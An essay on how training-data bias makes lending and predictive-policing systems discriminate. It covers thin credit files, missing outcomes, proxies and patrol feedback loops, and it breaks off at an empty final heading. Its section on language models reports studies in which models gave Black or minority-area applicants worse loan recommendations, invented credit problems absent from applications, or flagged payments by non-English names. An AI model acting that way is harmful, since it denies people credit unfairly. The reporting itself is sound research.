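# Training-data bias in automated lending and policing, and whether bias testing can prevent wrongful discrimination

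## What do lending and policing systems decide, and when is their discrimination an error?

Training-data bias occurs when a computer system learns to make predictions from past cases, and something about those cases leads it to treat one group of people worse than another. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets credit and on what terms. Police forces use them to decide where to patrol, whom to watch and whom to question about a crime. In both fields, a bad output affects a particular person, who may be refused a mortgage or spend a night in a cell.

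In the 1950s and 1960s, individual loan officers judged applicants, and some lenders would not give a single woman a mortgage unless a man co-signed it (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Congress responded in 1974 with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. Scoring formulas have since replaced much of the loan officer's judgement. They leave less room for personal prejudice, but a formula fitted to past outcomes can reproduce old inequalities without anyone intending it.

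### From stored records to a decision

Suppose a woman applies for a $10,000 loan. The lender has records of past borrowers' incomes and debts, and of how each loan turned out. These records are the training data. Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues (2021) explain in *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators* that an algorithm searches the training data for relationships between the variables, and that the set of relationships it finds is the model. The lender then runs the model on new applicants like her.

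Someone must first choose the label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict. The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but Kumar and colleagues point out that developers have to substitute something found in a file, such as whether a past borrower defaulted within a certain time. The inputs are also approximations, such as payment history, because nobody can measure reliability or financial stability directly.

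The model uses the applicant's inputs to produce a score, such as a 9% estimated chance of default. The lender then sets a cut-off for approving loans. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $6,000, lending is profitable on average when the chance of default is below one in seven, or about 14%. A lender that uses this threshold would approve the applicant, while a more cautious lender might set its cut-off at 8% and refuse her. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, treats the cut-off as each bank's own choice, based on its appetite for risk. Finally, a loan officer or an automatic rule acts on the result.

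When a shop camera films a thief, a police detective can submit a frame to face-matching software. The maker trained the software on a large set of faces, labelled to show which pictures are of the same person. The software searches a separate collection held by the police, often custody photographs. It reduces each face to a string of numbers, compares the detective's frame with every photograph in the police collection, and gives each pair a similarity score. It reports the pairs that score above the face-match threshold, which serves the same purpose as the lender's cut-off. Raising the threshold returns fewer innocent lookalikes but misses more culprits. If the police collection has no picture of the thief, every candidate is innocent. An officer examines the candidates and decides whether any of them justifies further inquiry or an arrest.

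Some police tools predict where crime will occur. They learn from the times and locations of recorded crimes and rank areas by predicted crime, and a commander then decides where to send patrols. Other tools estimate the chance that a person will offend again. They learn from criminal histories, often using a new arrest as the label for reoffending. Courts also use these scores. The best-known example is COMPAS, which many US states and localities consult for bail, sentencing and parole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

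A wrong face match is easier to establish than a wrong prediction, because the man in the custody photograph either is the thief or is not. But if a tool gives each person in a group a 70% chance of reoffending and seven in ten of them do, the score was accurate, even for the three in ten who did not. Similarly, showing that a lender's model is faulty takes many cases, not just one reliable payer whom the lender turned down.

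### Protected groups, treatment and impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers religion, national origin, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. For mortgages, the Fair Housing Act adds disability and having children in the household. American law recognises two forms of discrimination against these groups, and the FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024) illustrates both.

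Disparate treatment means deciding about a person on the basis of a protected characteristic. In the FDIC's example, two couples apply to the same lender for car loans, and both credit reports contain adverse information. The lender discusses the report with the white couple, finds that the entry is wrong, and grants the loan. It refuses the minority couple without discussing their report. Many writers, including Akinwumi and colleagues, define disparate treatment as intentional, but the FDIC requires no proof of prejudice or conscious intent beyond the difference in treatment itself. A developer can introduce disparate treatment into an automated system by including race, or something very close to it, as an input.

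Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The FDIC gives the example of a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000. The rule applies to everyone but shuts out more minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. This disparity alone does not prove a violation. The lender can defend the rule as a business necessity, but may still lose if another rule would serve the same purpose with less harm. ICBA's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025) reports that the FDIC has since dropped disparate impact from its examinations. The concept is still the usual way to describe this kind of harm.

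These statutes bind lenders, not police forces, but the distinction also applies to policing. An officer who stops a driver for being Black treats that driver differently because of race. A patrol plan based only on crime statistics doesn't use anyone's race, but it may still put far more officers in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

A model can still discriminate by race after race is deleted from its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. The standard example is the ZIP code, the US postcode. Because American housing is segregated, a model that predicts repayment from ZIP codes may exclude a disproportionate number of Black borrowers without any record of their race. Some scholars prefer a narrower definition, in which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of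 its link to the protected group. ZIP code would not qualify under that definition, since it also reflects income and wealth. The broader definition is more useful for understanding what a model can do, because models can combine inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Talia Gillis that the variables in US mortgage data, taken together, predict race better than ZIP code does. A lender that removes suspicious inputs one at a time can therefore leave most of the information about race in the data.

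### Three situations under one word

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias so broadly that "unjust" and "inaccurate" appear in the same list. Many people use the word this way, which causes problems because a system can be either one without the other. The term covers at least three different situations.

**The system is wrong about one group more often.** This sense of bias is the closest to the statistician's. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, contrasts bias, which distorts results systematically, with random error, which balances out on average. In a well-known example, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was less accurate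 for women than for men, less accurate for darker skin than for lighter, and least accurate for dark-skinned women. They traced the gap, which has since narrowed, to training data with too few such faces. A representative sample might not have closed the gap, because if a group makes up 3% of the population, 3% of the training data may be too little to learn from. Other researchers blamed the makers' use of celebrity photographs. Famous women wear more make-up than most women, they argued, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female.

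**The system predicts the record correctly, but the record is a poor measure of what matters.** Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences in a year. Police patrol one heavily and make 40 arrests there, against 10 in the other. A tool trained on arrests will forecast four times as much crime in the first district, and if the patrols stay where they are, next year's arrests will match the forecast. The forecast is accurate for arrests but not for offences. The same thing happens in lending. Akinwumi and colleagues describe how lenders steered borrowers of colour with high credit scores into subprime mortgages, costlier loans meant for riskier customers, which led to disproportionate defaults. Those defaults happened, but they are misleading evidence of who could have repaid an ordinary mortgage.

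**The system predicts correctly, and the groups' circumstances differ.** Suppose the lender's records are all correct, and 5% of one group defaults compared with 10% of another, because the second group has lower incomes and less savings. An accurate model will refuse the second group more often. This situation is common in the United States because the average Black applicant has less income and wealth than the average white applicant.

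An inaccurate system is clearly in error. I would argue that a system that relies on a misleading record is also in error, because its labels don't match what they stand for. Comparing predictions with labels won't reveal this mismatch. Both systems produce erroneous discrimination, meaning unequal treatment of a group that arises because the system is wrong about its members. When unequal treatment instead reflects unequal circumstances, the prediction is right, and people disagree about whether acting on it is fair.

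Those who think it is fair for a score to rate one group as riskier than another can argue that the score's purpose is to predict risk. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires a given score to mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to, and an accurate model can meet that standard. Benjamin Eva goes further, arguing that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. There is also a practical argument that a loan the borrower cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the lender.

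On the other side, Deborah Hellman argues that if past injustice made a group poorer, a bank that refuses its members for being poor compounds that injustice. She thinks this gives the bank a moral reason to act otherwise, though other reasons can outweigh it. Benjamin Eidelson argues from consequences, holding that inequality along racial lines does harm of its own, whoever caused it. Eva's intuition also has counterexamples. Airports screen every passenger's bag although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and most people consider the uniform rule the fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out these positions without choosing between them. The two sides disagree about what a lender owes to people whose disadvantage it did not cause, and better data would not settle this because both can accept the prediction.

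A lender that sets credit limits by sex breaks the law even if sex predicts default, so disparate treatment need not involve a mistake. The three situations are also hard to separate in practice. A gap in default rates between two groups may come partly from thin data, partly from past steering and partly from real differences in income, and its size alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

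### Bias testing as a quality check

Product quality assurance is the set of checks that a maker or user runs before release and during use to see whether a product meets its requirements. For example, a kettle manufacturer might require that the lid stay shut at boiling point. It sets the number of failures it will tolerate, boils a sample of kettles, and uses the results to decide whether to ship. It then monitors returns.

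Bias testing means measuring a system's results or errors separately for each group and comparing them. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a "fairness bug" as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between the fairness conditions a system should meet and those it does meet. As with other bugs, engineers specify the required conditions, run test cases, report and repair the faults, test again, and monitor the system after release. In ordinary testing, an engineer can often judge a single output alone, such as a calculator's answer of 5 for 2 + 2, but a group disparity appears only across many people.

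A lender might require that its model not wrongly refuse reliable payers in one group much more often than in another, and set the maximum gap at three percentage points. To test this, it runs the model on 1,000 borrowers from each group who repaid, taken from past loans kept out of the training data. The model would have refused 80 (8%) from one group and 130 (13%) from the other. The gap is five points, so the model fails. The developers look for the cause, perhaps too few cases from the second group, then retrain the model and repeat the test. Schwartz and colleagues recommend a thorough assessment of this kind at the end of development, to confirm that the system stays within limits fixed in advance. Someone with authority then decides whether to release the model. The lender continues monitoring because next year's applicants may not resemble last year's.

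The comparison could equally use approval rates or some other measure. The choice matters because the measures can conflict and because it determines what counts as a defect. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) treats bias as a defect in software quality because a biased model has trouble assigning the correct labels to privileged and unprivileged groups. That description fits a system that is wrong about one group more often, which the lender's test above would catch. It fits a system trained on a misleading record less well. The place-predicting tool trained on arrests would pass any test that used arrests as the right answer, unless someone had also required evidence that arrests track offences. Where groups' circumstances differ, a model whose scores are equally accurate for both groups can fail the lender's test. Unless its predictions are perfect, such a model will usually refuse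 a larger share of the reliable payers in the group that defaults more often, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of COMPAS illustrates for reoffending. The lender cannot tell from the gap alone whether the model is faulty or the groups' circumstances are unequal.

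## How does flawed data lead a credit model to refuse some groups wrongly?

A credit file can be accurate and still contain too little information to distinguish reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Credit bureaus compile these files from records of a person's loans, cards and missed payments, so someone whom lenders have always refused has little in their file, which the industry calls a thin file. If lenders once refused to lend to most of a group, thin files can remain common in that group long after the lenders change their rules.

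### Thin files

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 500 people have a 95% chance of repaying and 500 have a 65% chance. The lender requires at least an 85% chance. Members of the first group have full credit files, so the lender can tell the good risks from the bad, approving the first 500 and refusing the others.

Members of the second group have thin files, which give only a rough signal, "good" or "bad", that is right 60% of the time. Of the 500 good risks, 300 get a good signal, and so do 200 of the 500 poor risks. The average chance of repayment among people with a good signal is therefore 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83%. That is below 85%, so the lender approves nobody in the second group, including 500 people who are as reliable as those it approved in the first.

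The disparity comes entirely from the quality of the signal, which would have to be right two-thirds of the time before anyone in the second group got a loan. The lender calculated correctly, since 83% of the people with a good signal would repay, and it did not act on prejudice.

Thin files can also work in a group's favour. If the lender required only a 75% chance of repayment, it would approve the whole second group, because even applicants with a bad signal have an estimated chance of 77%. Poor information pulls every estimate towards the group's average, here 80%. The lender can therefore refuse good risks if its requirement is above that average, or approve poor risks if it is below.

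In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million anonymised US consumers from 2009 to 2017 to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, about 7% lower. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, against 0.868 for everyone else. Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses and put all minorities into one category, so these figures don't show differences between Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants.

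Thin credit files were part of the reason. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have so few accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default on file, and the score was less accurate for people with such defaults.

A refusal adds no repayment history to the applicant's file, so the next lender sees the same thin file and may refuse again. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. Blattner and Nelson describe it as a potential consequence of their findings but did not measure how long it lasts.

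### Missing outcomes

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so its data has no repayment outcomes for the people it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender measuring fairness only on accepted applicants will miss any disparity among those it rejected.

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused, which affects both training and testing. Suppose a lender used to approve members of one group only if they had a large deposit. Its records contain no members of that group with a small deposit, so a model trained on them has to predict how such people would behave without any examples. The bias test in the previous section has a related weakness, because its sample of past borrowers could not include reliable people whom the lender had refused.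 Blattner and Nelson found that the accuracy gaps between groups tended to be smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants, so a lender that checks only its own loans would probably underestimate the gaps.

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused, so some use reject inference to estimate how those applicants would have performed. One method finds accepted applicants with similar files and assumes that the refused ones would have repaid at the same rate. The assumption fails if the original decision used information that is absent from the file. Suppose 100 people have identical thin files, and a loan officer interviews them and approves the 40 with steady jobs. If 36 of the 40 repay, the method predicts a 90% repayment rate for the other 60, which is probably too high. A cruder method counts every refusal as a default, so anyone the officer refused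 out of prejudice would appear in the training data as a defaulter.

In 2004, Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind reject inference and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026). The method can also easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small Malaysian businesses that was fitted only to approved applicants and then applied to 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of the 264 as low risk. The paper takes this as evidence that the rejections were well founded, but nobody had observed whether any of those applicants would have repaid. The result shows that the model's ratings match the lender's earlier decisions, which is unsurprising because those decisions selected its training data.

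Blattner and Nelson found better evidence in applicants' other debts. People who fail to get a mortgage often have a credit card or a car loan, and over 90% of the applicants in their sample had at least one loan product on file. The researchers checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on one of these debts within two years. Among approved applicants, they confirmed that falling behind on other debts was correlated with falling behind on the mortgage. The method leaves out people with no credit at all, whose files are the thinnest.

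### Proxies

An example shows how much of race's influence a proxy can preserve. Suppose lenders steered one group into expensive loans, and 12% of its borrowers defaulted, compared with 4% in the other group. With equal loan terms, both groups would have defaulted at 4%. A model trained on these loans with race as an input would predict a 12% default rate for the first group and 4% for the second.

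Now the developer removes race from the model's inputs but keeps the applicant's district. There are two districts of equal size. The steered group makes up 80% of the population in the East and 20% in the West, so past default rates are 10.4% in the East and 5.6% in the West. The model predicts each district's rate for everyone who lives there. Its average prediction is now 9.4% for the steered group and 6.6% for the other. Removing race has cut the gap from eight percentage points to about three. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it will refuse the entire East, which means 80% of the steered group and 20% of the other. Adding more inputs that differ between the groups could bring the predictions closer to the original 12% and 4%.

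How much this happens in real credit models is less clear. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues distinguished two ways a more powerful model can change how groups fare. One is triangulation, in which the model reconstructs an excluded characteristic from the permitted inputs, as in the example above. The other is flexibility, in which the model fits relationships that a simpler formula misses. For instance, if default risk rises steeply at very low incomes, a straight-line formula will understate the risk of the poorest applicants. A flexible model will correct this, and a group with more of these applicants will then look riskier.

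Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages using both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning, and the researchers attributed the changes in predictions mainly to the machine-learning models' greater flexibility. They studied the effect of the technology, not how much of the gap between groups comes from poor data and how much from borrowers' circumstances. If a flexible model raises a group's predicted risk because it is more accurate, deleting proxies for group membership will not address the cause.

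Blattner and Nelson also give reason to doubt that proxies explain much of the problem in ordinary credit scores. Their machine-learning models were better than a simple formula at predicting who belonged to a minority, but the accuracy gaps between groups were similar under both. They also cite earlier work which found that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as proxies for race. This is compatible with Gillis's finding, discussed in the previous section, that mortgage variables together predict race well. A model may contain enough information to identify race without gaining much from using it, and a mortgage application includes details that a credit score leaves out, such as the property's location.

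### A model fitted mainly to the majority

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all cases. If the data cover 900 people from one group and 100 from another, training will usually favour an adjustment that improves predictions for the 900, even if it makes those for the 100 worse. For example, frequent changes of address might be a sign of financial trouble in the larger group but of seasonal work in the smaller one. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will penalise people who move often in both.

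Blattner and Nelson tested two remedies for this problem: fitting a separate model to each group and giving the smaller group's cases more weight. They trained models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 variables from their credit reports. Neither remedy meaningfully reduced the accuracy gap, which suggests that this was not the main problem. The separate models also relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that the signs of future default were much the same in each group. The minority files did, however, contain less information.

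Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about modelling. They compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model and found theirs more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, which they attribute to its better performance with low-quality data. These borrowers rose in the rankings as a result. Albanesi and Vamossy measured how much a better model improves predictions for disadvantaged groups, while Blattner and Nelson measured whether the gap between groups closes. Accuracy can improve for everyone while the gap stays the same. Even so, the studies differ on how much a lender can achieve without new data. A lender that finds a disparity has good reason to try a better model, but should not assume that rebalancing the training data will fix it.

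### How much of the gap is error?

Blattner and Nelson estimate that 46–53% of the accuracy gaps come from differences in the make-up of credit files, including thin files, files with past defaults, and files that show only a few kinds of borrowing. Not all of these differences are flaws in the data. A past default is a real event, although it makes the score a less reliable predictor of what the person will do next.

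The rest of the accuracy gap was mostly among people with no past default, for whom the score has to predict a first default. The researchers suspected that loans missing from the bureau's records might explain it, but adding data on payday loans, which are small, expensive, short-term loans, did not help. They propose that minority and low-income households have less stable incomes, which makes default harder to predict. That would be a real difference in circumstances, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

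Blattner and Nelson built a statistical model of a mortgage lender to measure how noisy scores affect loan approvals. About 35% of minority applicants were approved, compared with more than 50% of non-minority applicants. When the researchers made the scores equally precise for both groups without changing the groups' underlying risks, the minority approval rate rose by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people the lender would have wanted to approve had it known their true risk.

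For low-income applicants, the same change added only 0.8 points. Better information revealed good risks the lender had been refusing, but also poor risks it had been approving, as in the example with the 75% requirement. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including bell-shaped distributions of risk, and on estimates of how marginal applicants would perform. Those estimates, which were weaker for low-income applicants, came from periods when banks relaxed their standards before a regulatory examination.

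A different method gives what looks like a more reassuring answer. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that observable risk factors, such as credit scores and debt, explain most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of it. (Automated underwriting does not remove every disparity: *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates it with smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost.)

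This result does not contradict Blattner and Nelson's. Bhutta and colleagues took the credit score as given and asked whether lenders treat applicants with similar files alike, while Blattner and Nelson asked whether the score is equally informative about everyone. A lender could treat every applicant with a score of 640 identically and still refuse more of the reliable payers in the group whose scores are noisier. Bhutta and colleagues' study is mostly about disparate treatment, and it leaves open how much of the gap it attributes to risk is really due to error in the scores.

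Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau and Census data for the US population and found that large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown had appeared by age 25. Their results suggest that these gaps come mainly from differences in delinquency, meaning failure to pay on time. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10–35% of the gaps in delinquency between groups. By following people who moved as children, the researchers also estimated that where someone grows up accounts for about half of the differences in delinquency between hometowns. This estimate does not apply to the gap between races.

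These findings make it harder to blame the whole score gap on thin files, since the missed payments did occur. But they do not show that lenders interpret those payments correctly. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, the delinquency gap usually begins with small debts, such as phone or utility bills sent to collectors, before any trouble with mortgages or car loans. The score's accuracy depends partly on whether an unpaid phone bill at 22 predicts mortgage payments at 35 equally well for everyone, which cannot be determined from the size of the delinquency gap.

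### When a language model reads the application

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast collections of text rather than from a lender's past loans, so associations about race in that text can affect a loan decision. Researchers test for this by giving a model two applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race. Any consistent difference in the model's responses must be due to that sign.

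Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, a gap equivalent to taking about 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with scores around 654. All eight models the researchers ran in April 2024 recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

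Lenders would not normally give a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested weaker signals of race. When they replaced the explicit label with names, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points. When they used cities with large or small Black populations, approvals did not differ significantly, but recommended interest rates were 0.06 percentage points higher for cities with large Black populations.

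The researchers then looked at 1,000 real loans with known outcomes and found that Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates, though in a sample that small the true difference could have been several percentage points either way. In conference slides, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that when they gave GPT-4 Turbo a borrower's race, it recommended interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, even after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value. When they withheld race, the adjusted difference was close to zero. This evidence suggests that the extra charge was an error.

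Tests of newer models have produced different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 synthetic credit files under 40 different names. The models rated the applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them. Across lending, hiring and medical triage, none of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The ratings were precise enough to rule out anything larger than a small difference, but the lending rankings were not.

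It is too early to conclude that the problem has gone away. Names produced only a small approval gap in the earlier experiment too, so some of the difference between the studies may come from the strength of the signal. Twelve files are also a narrow sample of the applications a lender receives. However, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the direction of bias in hiring decisions reversed between older and newer models, which is a good reason not to apply results from 2024 to a model released in 2026. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that open models could show no approval gap by name while still carrying racial information internally that could change their decisions.

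Neighbourhoods had much larger effects in a study of smaller models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) paired each of 8,373 real applications from areas with many minority residents with a copy placed in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. The application stated the area's income level and minority share, and the applicant's finances stayed the same. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the copies. Its average gap in denial rates across five states was 12 percentage points, compared with about 9, 4 and less than 1 for the other three models.

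One model, adapted for finance, cited poor credit history more often for applicants in some minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history. This omission also limits the study because, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, a model given no credit score may rely more on the neighbourhood than it would with a full application. They did not test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

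The two mortgage experiments also produced different results when the researchers instructed the models to avoid bias. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, with mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A lender would have to test the instruction on the model it plans to use.

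A language model can also affect an application without deciding it, for example by sorting the documents that an underwriter reads. *MortarBench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted payments from named people into applicants' bank statements and asked seven models to find money of foreign origin. The models flagged payments from people with English names 15.7% of the time. For other names, the rate was on average 58.3 percentage points higher, although a name does not show where a payment came from. An underwriter who relied on those flags could question some applicants about ordinary domestic payments, and a test that compared only final approval decisions might not reveal that the flags were the reason.

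## How do police records mislead systems that predict crime?

Police records omit crimes that no officer discovers and nobody reports, just as a lender has no repayment history for the people it refused. Recorded crime in a district therefore depends on how many officers patrol there and how readily residents call them, as well as how much crime takes place.

Police strategy can greatly change the number of arrests. New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after the force changed where and how it enforced the law. The highest proportion of arrests was in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

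Reports from the public depend less on patrols, but they are also incomplete. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) calculated that at national reporting rates, the public would report only about 40% of a mix of crimes like Baltimore's. Reporting also varies from place to place. They describe a simulation of crime in Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, based on how often people in each district suffered crimes and how often they reported them. Two prediction models trained on the reported crimes found fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the actual crime rate, so the likely harm in those districts is too little protection.

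### From records to patrols

PredPol was reportedly among the most widely used systems for predicting where crime will happen. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted it from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to The Markup (2021), a US news outlet that investigates technology. The software divides a city into 500-by-500-foot boxes and selects which ones police should patrol on each shift. It uses the type, place and time of past incidents, but not residents' race.

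Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, set out the formula for the expected rate of incidents in a box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the expected rate for a while, where θ sets the size of the effect and ω sets how fast it fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.10 incidents a day, with θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.027 and one ten days ago adds 0.011, so today's forecast is about 0.14.

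The formula doesn't count burglaries that police never recorded. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it predicts where police will record incidents, which may differ from where crime happens.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but the police hold 60 past records from North and 40 from South, perhaps because of an old crackdown. Each morning, the force sends its only patrol to the district with more records. On the first day, the patrol goes to North and logs one incident. The count is now 61 to 40, so the patrol returns to North the next day and logs another. After 100 days, North has 160 records and South still has 40.

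North's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%, although both districts have the same amount of crime, because no officer was in South to record the crimes there. The forecast also appears to succeed every day, since the patrol always finds an incident where the system sent it. The patrol would have stayed in North permanently even if the starting count had been 51 to 49.

Ensign and colleagues studied a less rigid rule, using an urn of coloured balls to represent the records. Red balls could stand for North and black balls for South. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with 60% of the balls has a 60% chance of getting the next patrol.

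If the districts have equal crime, the proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance and on the starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black, that value follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, so it averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. On average, the old imbalance lasts indefinitely. If the force had chosen the district by tossing a fair coin each day, its new records would have shown that the two had equal crime.

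A small difference in crime rates makes the result much worse. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11% of visits to North and 10% of visits to South. Ensign and colleagues want to distribute patrols in proportion to crime, which would give North 52.4% of them. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, 52.4% of new balls will be red on average at first. But once red balls make up 52.4% of the urn, North also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and its expected share of new balls rises to 54.8%. Because more patrols produce more records, which bring more patrols, Ensign and colleagues proved that every patrol eventually goes to North.

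Reports from the public weaken this loop, because residents of South can report a burglary even when the patrol is elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues showed this in a simulation of two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the simulation used only incidents that officers discovered, the first area ended up with all the patrols. When it gave equal weight to discoveries and public reports, the error was much smaller. By their formula, the first area would receive about 60% of patrols. This result assumes that people in both areas report crime equally often.

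The correction proposed by Ensign and colleagues keeps a smaller share of the incidents police discover in areas they patrol more. Suppose a force sends 90 patrols to one district, North, and 10 to another, South, and each patrol finds one incident. The force keeps 10% of North's 90 incidents and 90% of South's 10, which leaves nine from each. The correction doesn't discount incidents reported by the public, because those reports didn't depend on the patrols. A force can filter its data this way before giving it to the software, without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times. Without the filter, the allocation of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. With the filter, it fluctuated around that ratio.

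The correction needs some patrols in every district. In the first example nobody visits South, so there are no discoveries there to count more heavily. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people in North for behaviour they would ignore in South, it will adjust for the number of patrols but not for the extra searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded incidents do not track true crime rates.

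### The Oakland simulation

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland police records of drug crimes. They chose drug crimes because health surveys offer a separate estimate of drug use. They combined a national survey with census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

Estimated drug users lived all over Oakland, but police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority areas, according to Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reported that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, despite similar drug use.

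According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, this disparity appeared before Isaac and Lum simulated any feedback, so the old records were enough to produce it. When they then assumed that officers would find additional crimes in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted more and more crime there.

Critics of HRDAG's research on PredPol objected that the software learns from crime reports rather than arrests and does not predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, HRDAG's researchers replied that their data included reports that had not led to an arrest, and that any reasonable model trained on the same records would have made similar predictions. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. The researchers answered that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for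 possession rather than dealing.

These replies support the general point that a model will reproduce gaps in its records, but they do not show that the disparity would be as large for burglary. Burglary victims usually know about the crime and can report it, whereas police often discover drug possession only by searching someone. The objection that PredPol does not predict drug crime was also only partly right. The Markup later found that some forces had used it to predict drug crime, with nearly 9,600 such predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey. The company said it advised clients against this.

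### PredPol's actual predictions

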